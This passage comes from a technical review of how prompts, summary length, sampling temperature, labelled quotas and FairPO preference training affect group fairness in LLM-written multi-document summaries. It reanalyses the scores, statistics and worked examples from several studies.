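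This shows that the direction matters, but not that prompts cannot affect it. A prompt works by changing a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as an intervention on activations and develops ways to imitate it by adjusting them directly. *AxBench* (2025) compared the two approaches and found direct adjustment "far behind" simple prompting. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction accounts for only part of the difference between positive and negative versions of a text. After they removed it, between 83 and 91% of the size of the difference remained.

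Prompts can change how a summary treats politics. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for a left-leaning summary, Gemini labelled 89% of GPT-5's summaries as left, but only 12% of Qwen 3 14B's. The failures seem to reflect the limits of particular models more than a general limit on what prompts can change.

There are simpler explanations for the flat score. Of the four prompts, only the one with publisher leanings mentions sentiment towards people and groups, which it instructs the model to preserve. A request for objective language could even make the model less likely to preserve it.

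Chance also raises the score, because a summary mentions each person only a few times. Suppose 40% of the source's sentences about a politician are negative and the rest are neutral, and the summary has four sentences about him, drawn at random from the source. The average distance would be 0.21 by chance alone, while the models scored 0.28 to 0.34. Errors by the sentiment classifier would raise the chance level further.

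Another cause may be that the classifier confuses criticism by a person with criticism of that person, as one of the paper's own examples suggests. The example concerns Rudy Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, and the jailing of Trump's former campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. The source articles mostly quote Giuliani, with phrases like "Giuliani told the paper", and 93% of the sentences about him count as neutral. The summary turns the quotations into reports such as "Giuliani criticises the judge's decision", and half of its sentences about him count as negative, although that sentence reports criticism of the judge and isn't hostile to Giuliani. If the classifier often makes this mistake, any summary that condenses quotations will score badly, whatever the prompt.

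Even a perfect version of this score would leave out the direction of the change, which matters most for political fairness. Xia and colleagues measured the direction and found that the browsers toned down 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. A closer reading of some summaries suggested that the asymmetry may come from how the articles express their views rather than from any preference in the models.

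### Whether mid-sized models are fairest

*When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that mid-sized models did best overall, based partly on the area each model covers on a chart with five axes. That area depends on the order of the axes, so a plain average is a safer test. The averages below use the scores in the paper's baseline table, rescaled so that the worst of the 13 models gets 0 and the best gets 1 on each measure.

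| Family | Average score, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.37, 0.55, **0.79**, 0.53 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B, 70B) | 0.37, 0.40, **0.59**, 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 32B, 72B) | 0.26, 0.52, **0.63**, 0.54, 0.60 |

A mid-sized model comes first in each family, but some of these leads are less secure than others. Without the entities score, Qwen 72B ranks above Qwen 7B. Gemma 12B has the best average of all the models but the worst distance from the source's proportions in its family, so someone who cares mainly about ratio fairness would do better with a different Gemma model. The average also weights the equality gap and the ratio distance equally, although both depend on the same doubtful classifier.

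The researchers support their finding with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among several causes. It attributes 81 to 89% of the variation to model size. But only two sizes, 1 and 3 billion parameters, occur in more than one family. The 12-billion model is always Gemma and the 8-billion model always Llama, so the analysis can barely separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of individual models. The Llama family also mixes releases, with the 8B model from version 3.1, the two smaller ones from 3.2 and the 70B model from 3.3.

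The table shows that larger size did not guarantee fairness among these 13 models. This supports testing a cheaper model before paying for a large one, but it doesn't establish a general rule about the best size. The main fairness comparison of the four prompts covers only mid-sized models, so it doesn't show whether the largest models followed the prompts more closely.

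## Changing the length of the summary

Asking for a different length is simpler than using any of the prompts above. The request doesn't mention fairness or groups, so the user doesn't need to know who wrote what. It can still affect fairness, because there are only a few ways to divide a short summary among groups.

Suppose the sentences in a summary are equally long, each represents one group, and the tolerance is 0.8, as in most of the BUR results. If women wrote 80% of the source and men 20%, women need at least 64% of the summary and men at least 16%. A one-sentence summary fails because it leaves out one group. A two-sentence summary also fails, because an even split gives women only 50% and any other split leaves out one group. A three-sentence summary can pass, with two sentences for women and one for men. If women wrote 90% of the source, they need at least 72% of the summary, so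 two sentences out of three are too few, but three out of four are enough.

In general, group $v$ needs $\tau \cdot p_x(v) \cdot n$ of the $n$ sentences, rounded up to a whole number. A summary can pass only if these whole numbers fit into $n$:

$$\sum_{v} \lceil \tau \cdot p_x(v) \cdot n \rceil \le n$$

The table applies this to several sources.

| Shares of the source | Fewest sentences that can pass |
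|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2 (but 3 cannot pass) |
| 70% and 30% | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | 3 |
| 90% and 10% | 4 |
| 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% (six, one and one of eight articles) | 5 |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 6 |
| 37.5%, 25% and three groups with 12.5% | 8 |

A source might consist of eight Amazon reviews, three with five stars, two with four, and one each with three, two and one. A summary that represents each rating in proportion to its number of reviews would need eight sentences. Equal fairness, which gives every group the same space, is easier to achieve in a short summary because one sentence per group is enough, however uneven the source is. For these reviews, that would take five sentences.

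Real sentences often report the views of more than one group. If women praised Claritin and men complained about it, a summary might read "Claritin stopped the sneezing and itchy eyes within an hour and lasted all day, but caused drowsiness". Fourteen of its 17 words, or 82%, report the women's view, so this sentence could count as fair for the source that is 80% female. The number of separate points therefore limits fairness more than the number of sentences does. But one sentence holds only a few points, so very short summaries should be less fair on average.

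### One, three and five sentences

Zhang and colleagues tested summary length with GPT-3.5 on the Claritin tweets. They added "Summary it in" and a number of sentences to the baseline prompt, and compared limits of one, three and five sentences with no limit. Three sentences gave the best BUR and UER, and one sentence gave the worst. With no limit, 51.11% of the summaries were unfair, so asking for three sentences lowered that figure and asking for one raised it.

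The researchers singled out the three-sentence request after seeing all four results, so its lead would probably shrink on new tweets. The request may also have changed the length very little, since the two baseline summaries printed in the paper have two and three sentences. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model or another kind of source, so the result covers only one model and one set of tweets.

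Zhang and colleagues explain that balancing the groups is harder when there are too many or too few sentences. The arithmetic supports the claim about too few sentences, but not the one about too many. Five sentences can exactly match a source that is 80% female, but with three the closest split is 67% to 33%. The artificial summaries that the researchers used to check their scores are consistent with this, since five tweets in the right proportions were enough for a nearly fair score.

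GPT-3.5 was not given the authors' genders, so it could not select statements to match a particular gender split. But even random selection produces fairer summaries when they are longer. The earlier calculation was for ten randomly chosen statements, and the next table extends it to shorter summaries.

| Number of statements | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair summaries, source split 50/50 | 100% | 100% | 38% | 34% |
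| Unfair summaries, source split 80/20 | 100% | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| UER, source split 50/50 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| UER, source split 80/20 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The poor result for one-sentence summaries fits this table, but the advantage of three sentences over five does not. GPT-3.5's baseline UER of 7.53 is about what randomly selecting five to ten statements would produce. Much of the unfairness on the Claritin tweets could therefore come from the small number of points in each summary, without the model favouring either gender.

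The scoring method may partly explain why five sentences did worse than three. Word matching pulls the shares towards equality, and this pull remains in a longer summary, while chance differences average out. Suppose that women wrote 80% of the source and need 64% of the matches to pass, but each match has only a 60% chance of counting for them. About 42% of summaries would pass by luck with 25 matches, but only about 24% with 100. The Claritin summaries are short, so this effect may be small.

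The extra sentences may also have been poor. Annotators rated 20 summaries of each length, and the five-sentence ones were much harder to read.

| | One sentence | Three sentences | Five sentences | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability and fluency (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 4.60 | 2.90 | 4.40 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 4.60 | 3.70 | 4.30 |
| Summaries with a factual error | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

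Zhang and colleagues note that readability and coherence fall as length rises, but they don't explain why they fall so steeply at five sentences. GPT-3.5 could certainly write five fluent sentences, so perhaps a handful of tweets, many of them jokes, didn't contain enough material, and the model padded the summary or strung together fragments of tweets. If so, the difficulty of balancing five sentences explains little of the worse fairness score, and five-sentence summaries of longer reviews might score better.

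All three length requests produced more summaries with errors than the baseline prompt did. The increase for the three-sentence request is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The increase for the one-sentence request is about two standard errors. A model that has to fit many tweets into one sentence may well generalise too far. The one-sentence summaries were the least fair and had the most errors, but they were also the easiest to read and the most coherent, so a reader would have little reason to suspect these problems.

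### When a prompt also changes the length

If a fairness instruction makes summaries longer or shorter, the change in length alone may change the score and distort the comparison between prompts. The political news prompt with publisher leanings had this problem because it asked for a "concise" summary.

The equality gap between left, centre and right in that study is especially sensitive to summary length. The same calculation that gave a chance gap of 25 points for 15 sentences gives these figures for other lengths.

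| Sentences in the summary | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap by chance (points) | 56 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 18 |

A prompt that shortened summaries from 15 sentences to 10 would widen the gap by about six points, even if the model treated the three sides as before. For comparison, the baseline gaps of the 13 models in the news study differ by at most 13 points. The effect is smaller when one label dominates, but a difference of a few points means little unless the summaries are of similar length.

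Several recent studies check for this. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports the length of each method's summaries, and those from one method, PINE, tended to be shorter. *DOCKET* (2026) compares language models' comments on proposed US regulations with those sent in by people. It also tests the effect of comment length, because a longer comment makes more claims and so matches more of the claims in human comments.

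Asking for the same length in both prompts helps, but models don't always comply. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often wrote less than its word budget allowed, and its method includes a correction for this. Measuring the actual length of the summaries is safer. If an instruction produces 60-word summaries and the baseline prompt produces 45-word ones, running the baseline again with a request for 60 words would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of length.

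### More space without a larger share

A longer summary can help a small group without improving its BUR or UER, because both scores depend only on groups' shares. If a summary doubles from 50 to 100 words and a minority's share stays at 10%, the minority gets ten words instead of five, which may be enough to state a reason as well as a complaint.

Coverage, the proportion of the source's content that appears in the summary, is a better measure of this benefit. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, measured it on 245 news stories with ten articles each. Every story came with questions that the articles answer in different ways, and GPT-4o judged how many of them could be answered correctly from the summary. With a plain prompt, the coverage of three of the models followed the length of their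 summaries:

| Model | Approximate length (words) | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 930 | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 410 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 290 | 24% |

GPT-4o is also the most capable of the three, so length may not explain all of its lead. Padmakumar and colleagues then showed that coverage can improve at roughly the same length. They had a model break the articles into key points, used a statistical method to select a varied set of those points, and had the model write the summary from them. Coverage rose to 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for Llama, and the summaries did not differ significantly in length from those written with the plain prompt. For a fourth model, Claude 3 Sonnet, coverage rose from 48% to 59%, but the lengths did differ, so some of its gain may come from length.

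A short text can even cover more views than a longer one. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), language models played the lawmakers of six Swiss parties and drafted joint statements of at most 200 tokens on 12 proposals put to a popular vote. The researchers compared these statements with the parties' full press releases. The statements generally covered more of the groups of similar views within a party, though the advantage varied between parties. The comparison favours the statements, because a press release is meant to present a party's position, not its internal disagreements, and because the simulated lawmakers helped write the statements that were then compared with their own views.

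Length is a stricter limit in a large public consultation. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, models summarised 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy at once. In a 300-word summary of that many opinions, a proportional share for a single participant is less than a third of a word. The share for a view held by 2% of participants is six words, which is enough to name an objection but hardly to explain it. In the models' summaries of the 1,000 opinions, the gap in representation between self-described minorities and other participants reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also varied the number of opinions from 10 to 300. The average quality score, which includes how well a summary represents individual opinions, rose until there were about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Models may write more when they have more to summarise, so longer summaries could account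 for part of that rise.

*Generative Social Choice* shows how strict proportionality would use a larger word budget. In its example, 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite, and a tenth of the budget is enough to state either opinion fully. Two statements of that length would satisfy everyone, but the researchers reject the equal split as misleading. Their rule instead gives nine-tenths of the budget to the majority, and most of that space can only repeat or elaborate on the majority's first statement.

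## Changing the sampling temperature

A language model writes a summary one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program then draws one of them. The temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability becomes

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

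Here $T$ is the sampling temperature, not the softmax constant used in scoring. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. Below 1, likely options become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely option. Above 1, the probabilities become more equal. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same operation as rescaling the model's output before the softmax.

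Temperature could affect fairness because a minority's point may never be the most likely thing to write next. Suppose a summary makes three points, and at $T = 1$ each independently has a probability of 0.8 of coming from the majority and 0.2 of coming from the minority. At $T = 0$, all three always come from the majority. At $T = 0.5$, the minority's probability falls to $0.2^2 / (0.8^2 + 0.2^2)$, or about 5.9%, so the chance that all three come from the majority is $0.941^3$, or 83%. At $T = 1$, that chance is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

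The last column of the next table shows how often such a summary would count as unfair if the majority wrote 80% of the source and the tolerance were 0.8. As with the three-sentence summaries above, only a two-to-one split counts as fair.

| Temperature | Minority's chance in each slot | Summaries without any minority point | Unfair summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 97% | 97% |
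| 0.5 | 6% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 68% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 51% | 62% |
| 2 | 33% | 30% | 56% |

### Variation without a target

In this example a higher temperature weakens a fixed preference for the majority, but the formula does not include the groups' shares of the source. At $T = 1$ the minority gets 20% of the slots on average, which is its fair share only because the example gave it a probability of 0.2. With the same probability, the temperature would have to be about 3.4 for the average to match the minority's share if it had written 40% of the source, and about 0.47 if it had written 5%. A user would therefore need a different temperature for each source, and would have to know both the groups' shares and the model's probabilities to choose it.

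Even when the average is right, a single summary can be far from it. At $T = 1$, more than half of the summaries leave out the minority, while about one in ten gives it two or all three of the slots. Someone who generates several summaries can use this variation to pick the fairest, but most readers see only one.

A higher temperature can also make fair summaries unfair. In real models, each point depends on what the model has already written, so after two points of praise the most likely next point may be a complaint. Suppose the majority's point has a probability of 0.8 in each of the first two slots and the minority's point has a probability of 0.8 in the third. At $T = 0$, every summary has two majority points and one minority point and therefore passes, but at $T = 1$, 42% of summaries fail.

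The example also exaggerates the effect of temperature, because the model samples tokens rather than opinions. In a real summary, many of the samples are choices between words such as "some" and "several" or "drug" and "medication", which don't change whose view the sentence reports.

*Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) tested a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters at temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures tended to bring the spread of its answers closer to that of the whole population, but they made its predictions for individuals worse, and temperature 0 gave the smallest individual errors. Judging a summariser by its average over thousands of summaries is similar to looking at the whole population, whereas the reader of one summary depends on the individual result.

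### The test on the Claritin tweets

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the Claritin tweets at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. At 0, BUR was 51.11% and UER was 7.53 points, as in their other tests. Both scores fell as the temperature rose. The researchers attribute this to the model producing more diverse text at higher temperatures, which makes some of the summaries fairer.

The paper calls the decrease significant but reports no test of it. By the rough calculation used for the fairness instruction, BUR would have to fall by about 3.8 points, to roughly 47.3%, to reach the usual threshold for significance. The paper also mentions no repeated runs, which would have been especially useful here. A model writes nearly the same summary each time at a temperature of 0, but at 1 a second run gives different summaries and a somewhat different BUR.

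The improvement may be due simply to longer summaries. Zhang and colleagues print one pair of summaries in which the summary at temperature 0 is unfair and the one at a higher temperature is fair. The unfair summary has two sentences and 35 words, and the fair one has four sentences and 60 words. (The higher temperature is 1 in the summary's label but 2 in the caption.) Length alone can change the score, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the average length at each temperature.

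Most of the tweets in the source for this pair are by women. One woman says Claritin-D clears up sinus pressure, one expects a night without snoring, and one answers a question about overdosing. Another is allergic to cats and lists red eyes, sneezing and hives. The men mostly repeat the pun on Claritin-D, though one says he needs some of the drug.

At temperature 0, GPT-3.5's summary included relief from allergies and sinus pressure, the snoring, and concerns about overdosing. At temperature 1, the summary left out the snoring, added the sneezing and red eyes, and ended with a statement that many reviewers were satisfied. The additions come from the women, except for a remark that some users need Claritin, which could come from either gender. Neither summary includes the joke.

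In a hand count of matching words, the men's share still rises from 3 of 20 matches (15%) to 8 of 37 (22%). All eight are the words "some", "to", "the" and "Claritin". Like the earlier hand count, this one does not reproduce the researchers' verdict, because men wrote only about 16% of the words in the source, so the summary at temperature 0 would also have passed. But it shows how a longer summary can raise a group's score with little or no content from that group.

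Annotators rated 20 summaries at each temperature:

| | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability and fluency (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.35 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Summaries with a factual error | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between quality and fairness, because higher temperatures introduce "noise tokens" into the text. Coherence fits this description, falling steadily by 0.6 points. Readability fits it less well, since it was better at 1 than at 0.7. With 20 summaries per setting, one or two bad ones can shift an average noticeably, and chance could easily explain the rise and fall in factual errors. A setting of 0.3 barely lowered quality, but it also changes almost nothing in the three-slot example, because the minority's chance in each slot is still only 1%.

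### Whether higher temperatures bring in more viewpoints

If higher temperatures made GPT-3.5's summaries fairer by bringing in more views, they should also bring more views into other kinds of text. Several 2026 studies tested this, and most found little or no effect.

In the most relevant study, *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) measured differences in opinion separately from differences in wording. Yao asked seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users, on topics such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model extracted the separate opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how far apart they were in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on this distance. The opinions at the two temperatures also overlapped about as much as those in two random halves of the answers at 0.7.

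By contrast, giving the model a one-sentence occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased diversity 2.5 times as much as the best low-effort alternative Yao tried. Another of these alternatives, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, helped about as little as raising the temperature. Collecting twenty answers from personas with different occupations is useful for simulating a focus group, but the method does not carry over directly to summarisation because a summariser has to report the views in its source.

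The range from 0.7 to 1.0 is narrow, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 and also found no significant effect. It tested four open models on 1,094 questions with divergent answers: Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4. A judge model scored whether each response was complete. Qwen3.6's responses were complete 15.81% of the time at temperature 0 and 16.00% at temperature 1. No model's rate changed by more than half a percentage point, and none of the changes was significant in a paired McNemar test. Because the test scored single responses, it is closer to a reader's situation than a comparison of many answers. However, the models had to recall the answers, whereas a summariser has them in the prompt.

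Two studies found clearer benefits. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answered survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. At low temperatures, their answers to several questions were concentrated on very few options. Higher temperatures substantially reduced this problem but produced more invalid responses. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 outputs at each of six temperatures between 0.2 and 2.0, and diversity increased with temperature. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much diversity as having it think in English at 2.0.

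The disagreement may be partly due to the kind of output. A single token can decide which view a survey answer expresses, so changing that token's probability can change the view, whereas the wording of a paragraph can vary while its view stays the same. This explanation is incomplete, though, because *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) also had models give ratings and found that a higher temperature changed the diversity of the ratings little. For most models, the change was statistically insignificant and was less than half of one additional rating category. The starting temperature may also matter, since a model that always gives the same answer at a temperature near 0 has more variety to gain than one that starts at 0.7.

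Temperature also has a practical upper limit. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, most models became incoherent at a temperature of 2.0, and Qwen produced gibberish. At 1.5 the open models wrote real words, but the researchers had to discard over 70% of the responses because they had the wrong format. They settled on 1 for these models. The temperature of 3.4 needed for the minority with 40% of the source in the example above is therefore too high to use.

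An older study, *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, examined temperature and two related settings in open-ended writing. Fairness across demographic groups changed significantly with the settings, and settings that produced more diverse text also produced more text with negative sentiment and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group). If the same happened in summaries of reviews, a high temperature might give critics more space because the model wrote more negatively, regardless of how many critics were in the source.

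None of these studies measured each group's share of a summary, so they do not contradict the scores from the Claritin test. But they weaken the explanation that the scores improved because GPT-3.5 covered more perspectives. A better test of that explanation would be to generate longer summaries at several temperatures, trim them to the same length and have people trace each statement to its source.

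### Who can still change the setting

Users of OpenAI's most capable models can no longer apply this remedy. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users cannot change their temperature.

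The restriction is older than these models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user who tried to set GPT-5 mini's temperature to 0.2 posted the resulting error message, according to which the model supports only the default value of 1. One participant thought that users of a reasoning model need not worry about temperature. Another objected that reasoning did not justify removing the setting, and expected the outputs to become more alike.

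Where the temperature can still be set, a developer has to turn off the model's reasoning to set it. For summaries, the loss of reasoning could outweigh the benefit of controlling the temperature, since the frequency-framed prompt lowered BUR most when combined with step-by-step reasoning. A developer could still write "think step by step" in the prompt with reasoning turned off, but no published test compares these combinations.

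Open models are less restrictive because whoever runs them controls how the model samples each token. The 2026 tests on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS depended on this control. It helps organisations that run their own summariser more than it helps ordinary users, because, as Huang and colleagues object, ordinary users rarely change a default.

The recommended temperature may already be the default, however. In the Claritin test, summaries were fairest at a temperature of 1, which is also the default stated in GPT-5's error message. Most published scores come from much lower temperatures. Zhang and colleagues ran their GPT, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 models at 0 and Alpaca at 0.1, and *REFER* also used temperatures close to 0. If the Claritin result holds for other models and sources, those scores somewhat understate the fairness of summaries generated at a default of 1, and people who use that default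 have nothing to gain from this remedy.

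## Prompting compared with quotas, selection and training

In the Claritin test, GPT-3.5 had to meet a quota for men without knowing which tweets men had written. In *Fair Summarization*, Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal (2024) gave the same model a label for each tweet's group. They used DivSumm, a collection of tweets on 25 topics from three groups, which its creators named White-aligned, Hispanic and African-American after the variety of English in the tweets. Each source set contains 60 tweets on one topic, 30 from each of two groups, and each summary consists of six tweets copied from the set. Three pairs of groups and 25 topics make 75 summaries per method. Because the two groups are always the same size, ratio fairness and equal fairness both require three tweets from each.

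### Quotas with labelled texts

In the FairGPT method, a program first labels every tweet with its group. The prompt then defines a fair summariser as one that selects the same number of sentences from each group, and instructs GPT-3.5 to select three from each. GPT-3.5 sometimes copies only part of a tweet, so the program finds the original with the longest matching sequence and puts the whole tweet into the summary. Finally, the program checks that the groups have equal numbers of tweets and that at least half of each sentence matches its original. If either check fails, GPT-3.5 tries again.

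The fairness score, F, is 1 − d/n, where d is the difference between the two groups' numbers of tweets in the summary and n is the total number of tweets in it. A summary with four tweets from one group and two from the other scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The other columns are automatic quality scores, for which higher is better. SUPERT compares a summary's meaning with that of a stand-in reference summary, and UniEval rates coherence, consistency and fluency.

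| Method | F | SUPERT | UniEval | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six random tweets | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.391 | −1.788 |
| Three random tweets from each group | 1.000 | 0.526 | 0.386 | −1.776 |
| FairExtract | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.411 | −1.801 |
| GPT-3.5 without a quota | 0.698 | 0.668 | 0.434 | −0.642 |
| FairGPT | 1.000 | 0.644 | 0.418 | −0.821 |

FairGPT gets a perfect score because its final check rejects any summary with a lower one. The reported average is 1.6 repetitions per summary, and no summary needed more than ten. If every attempt was equally likely to pass, the chance was about 63% if the first attempt counts as a repetition and about 38% if it doesn't. So even with labels, the prompt often failed on the first attempt, though some failures were probably copying errors rather than unequal numbers.

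GPT-3.5's score of 0.698 without a quota is what chance would produce. Drawing six tweets at random from two groups of 30 gives an expected F of 0.70, and only a third of draws split three and three. With 75 summaries, the standard error is about 0.03, so none of the methods without a quota differs clearly from a random draw. GPT-3.5 may have produced unbalanced summaries without favoring either group, as the earlier arithmetic for short summaries would predict.

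The quota lowered summary quality somewhat. FairGPT's lead over random tweets was about a sixth smaller than GPT-3.5's on SUPERT and BARTScore, and more than a third smaller on UniEval. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because the version without a quota used a different one, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In the example about Chicago that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues print, the two summaries share five of their six tweets. FairGPT replaced a White-aligned author's joke about "Kitchen Clown Bandits" with an African-American author's tweet about having nobody to see in the city.

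FairExtract, the researchers' other method, uses no prompt. It turns each tweet into a vector and pairs it with a tweet from the other group, keeping the total distance within pairs as small as possible. It then sorts the pairs into three clusters and takes the pair at the centre of each, which gives three tweets from each group. Its summaries score barely higher on quality than three tweets picked at random from each group. Matching tweets by similarity may also favour what the groups have in common, although the case for representing both groups rests on their differences. The researchers acknowledge that F is limited because it counts tweets and ignores their content.

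Both methods depend on copied tweets, whose authors a program can look up. To check newly written summaries in the same way, a program would first have to trace each statement to a group, and the result would be uncertain.

Li and colleagues tried labels with newly written summaries in their 2024 paper. They gave five models the label of every source text and asked for a summary that fairly represented the groups, without defining fairness. But they were testing which of two fairness scores better matched the models' own idea of fairness, and the published table contains only the difference between the changes in the two scores. Readers can't tell from it whether the summaries became fairer on either score.

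### Two measures based on coverage

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of a fairness prompt with training. It uses Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity, the two coverage-based scores from the 2024 paper.

To compute them, GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple statements. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimates the probability that each source text supports each statement. A text's coverage is its average probability over all the statements. Let $c(d)$ be the coverage of text $d$ minus the average coverage of all texts in the same source set. With $K$ groups, Equal Coverage (EC) is

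$$\text{EC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\text{average of } c(d) \text{ over the texts of group } k \text{ in one source set}\,\right|$$

The researchers average this over all the summaries. Coverage Parity (CP) uses the same formula but takes each group's average over its texts in all source sets, so leanings in opposite directions cancel out. Lower scores are better on both measures.

For example, a summary of equal numbers of positive and negative reviews might cover the positive ones with an average probability of 30% and the negative ones with 20%. Each group is 5 points from the overall average of 25%, so EC is 5. If the next summary favours the negative reviews by the same amount, its EC is also 5, but the CP of the two together is 0. If both favour the positive reviews, CP is 5. EC measures unfairness within single summaries, while CP measures how far many summaries consistently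 favour the same group.

CP can miss a bias whose direction depends on the source. In the 2024 paper, almost all models overrepresented whichever sentiment dominated a set of Amazon reviews. Llama 3.1 70B covered negative reviews 4.1 points more than average when most reviews were negative, and 1.1 points less when most were positive. The test collection contains equal numbers of mostly negative and mostly positive sets, so much of this bias cancels out in CP.

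The coverage scores also contradict some of the results above. By CP, most of the 13 models in the 2024 paper overrepresented negative reviews, whereas the statement labels in *REFER* implied that summaries contain far too little criticism. The two approaches count different things, since a complaint shared by four reviewers is one statement in the summary but covers four reviews. For news articles, all 13 models covered the left least, so this measure does not support the idea that models leave out the centre.

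### Training with FairPO

FairPO, the 2025 paper's method, is a form of preference tuning. It needs pairs of summaries of the same source, one to imitate and one to avoid, and it produces them without human raters:

1. The model summarises the full source set, and a program finds the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented group.
2. The program removes some texts of the overrepresented group, about 10%, and the model summarises the rest. It does the same for the underrepresented group.
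3. Of the three summaries, the one with the lowest EC becomes the chosen summary $S_c$, and the one with the highest EC becomes the rejected summary $S_r$.

Training then makes the chosen summary more probable and the rejected one less probable, given the full source set $D$. For a summary $S$, let

$$\rho(S) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(S \mid D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid D)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ a constant. The margin $m = \rho(S_c) - \rho(S_r)$ shows how far the model has already learned the preference. FairPO minimises

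$$\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\,w_r\,\rho(S_r) - w_c\,\rho(S_c)\,\bigr]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 3, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. If both weights, $w_r$ and $w_c$, equal 1, the training step is the same as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method that FairPO builds on.

The weights address the systematic tilt. During training, the program keeps a running estimate of how strongly recent summaries overrepresent each group, $O_k$, and underrepresent it, $U_k$. For a chosen summary that covers group $k$ by an amount $C_k$ above or below average, the weight for that group is

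$$w_{c,k} = \frac{2}{1 + (O_k/U_k)^{C_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, and $w_c$ is the average over the groups. If the model has been underrepresenting positive reviews twice as strongly as overrepresenting them, and $\tau$ is 1, a chosen summary that favours them by one unit gets a weight of 1.33. One that neglects them by one unit gets 0.67. For rejected summaries the rule is reversed.

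Li and colleagues trained three small open models on three collections: Amazon reviews sorted by sentiment, tweets sorted by political leaning, and tweets for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton. Each collection had 1,000 source sets for training and 300 for testing, and the summaries were about 50 words long. They repeated the experiment with three divisions of the data. They compared FairPO with ordinary DPO, OPTune (which gives more weight to pairs that differ more in EC), and a prompt based on the method of Zhang and colleagues. The table shows EC followed by CP, both multiplied by 100 and averaged over the collections.

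| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.14 / 1.30 | 5.12 / 1.57 | 5.11 / 1.35 |
| Fairness prompt | 4.80 / 0.79 | 4.68 / 0.88 | 4.78 / 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 / 0.94 | 4.39 / 1.03 | 4.46 / 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 / 0.69 | 4.17 / 0.65 | 4.35 / 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 / 0.50 | 4.04 / 0.43 | 4.15 / 0.46 |

The prompt reduced the systematic tilt by 39 to 52%, but unfairness within a summary by only 6 to 9%. FairPO reduced the tilt by 62 to 73% and unfairness within a summary by 12 to 21%.

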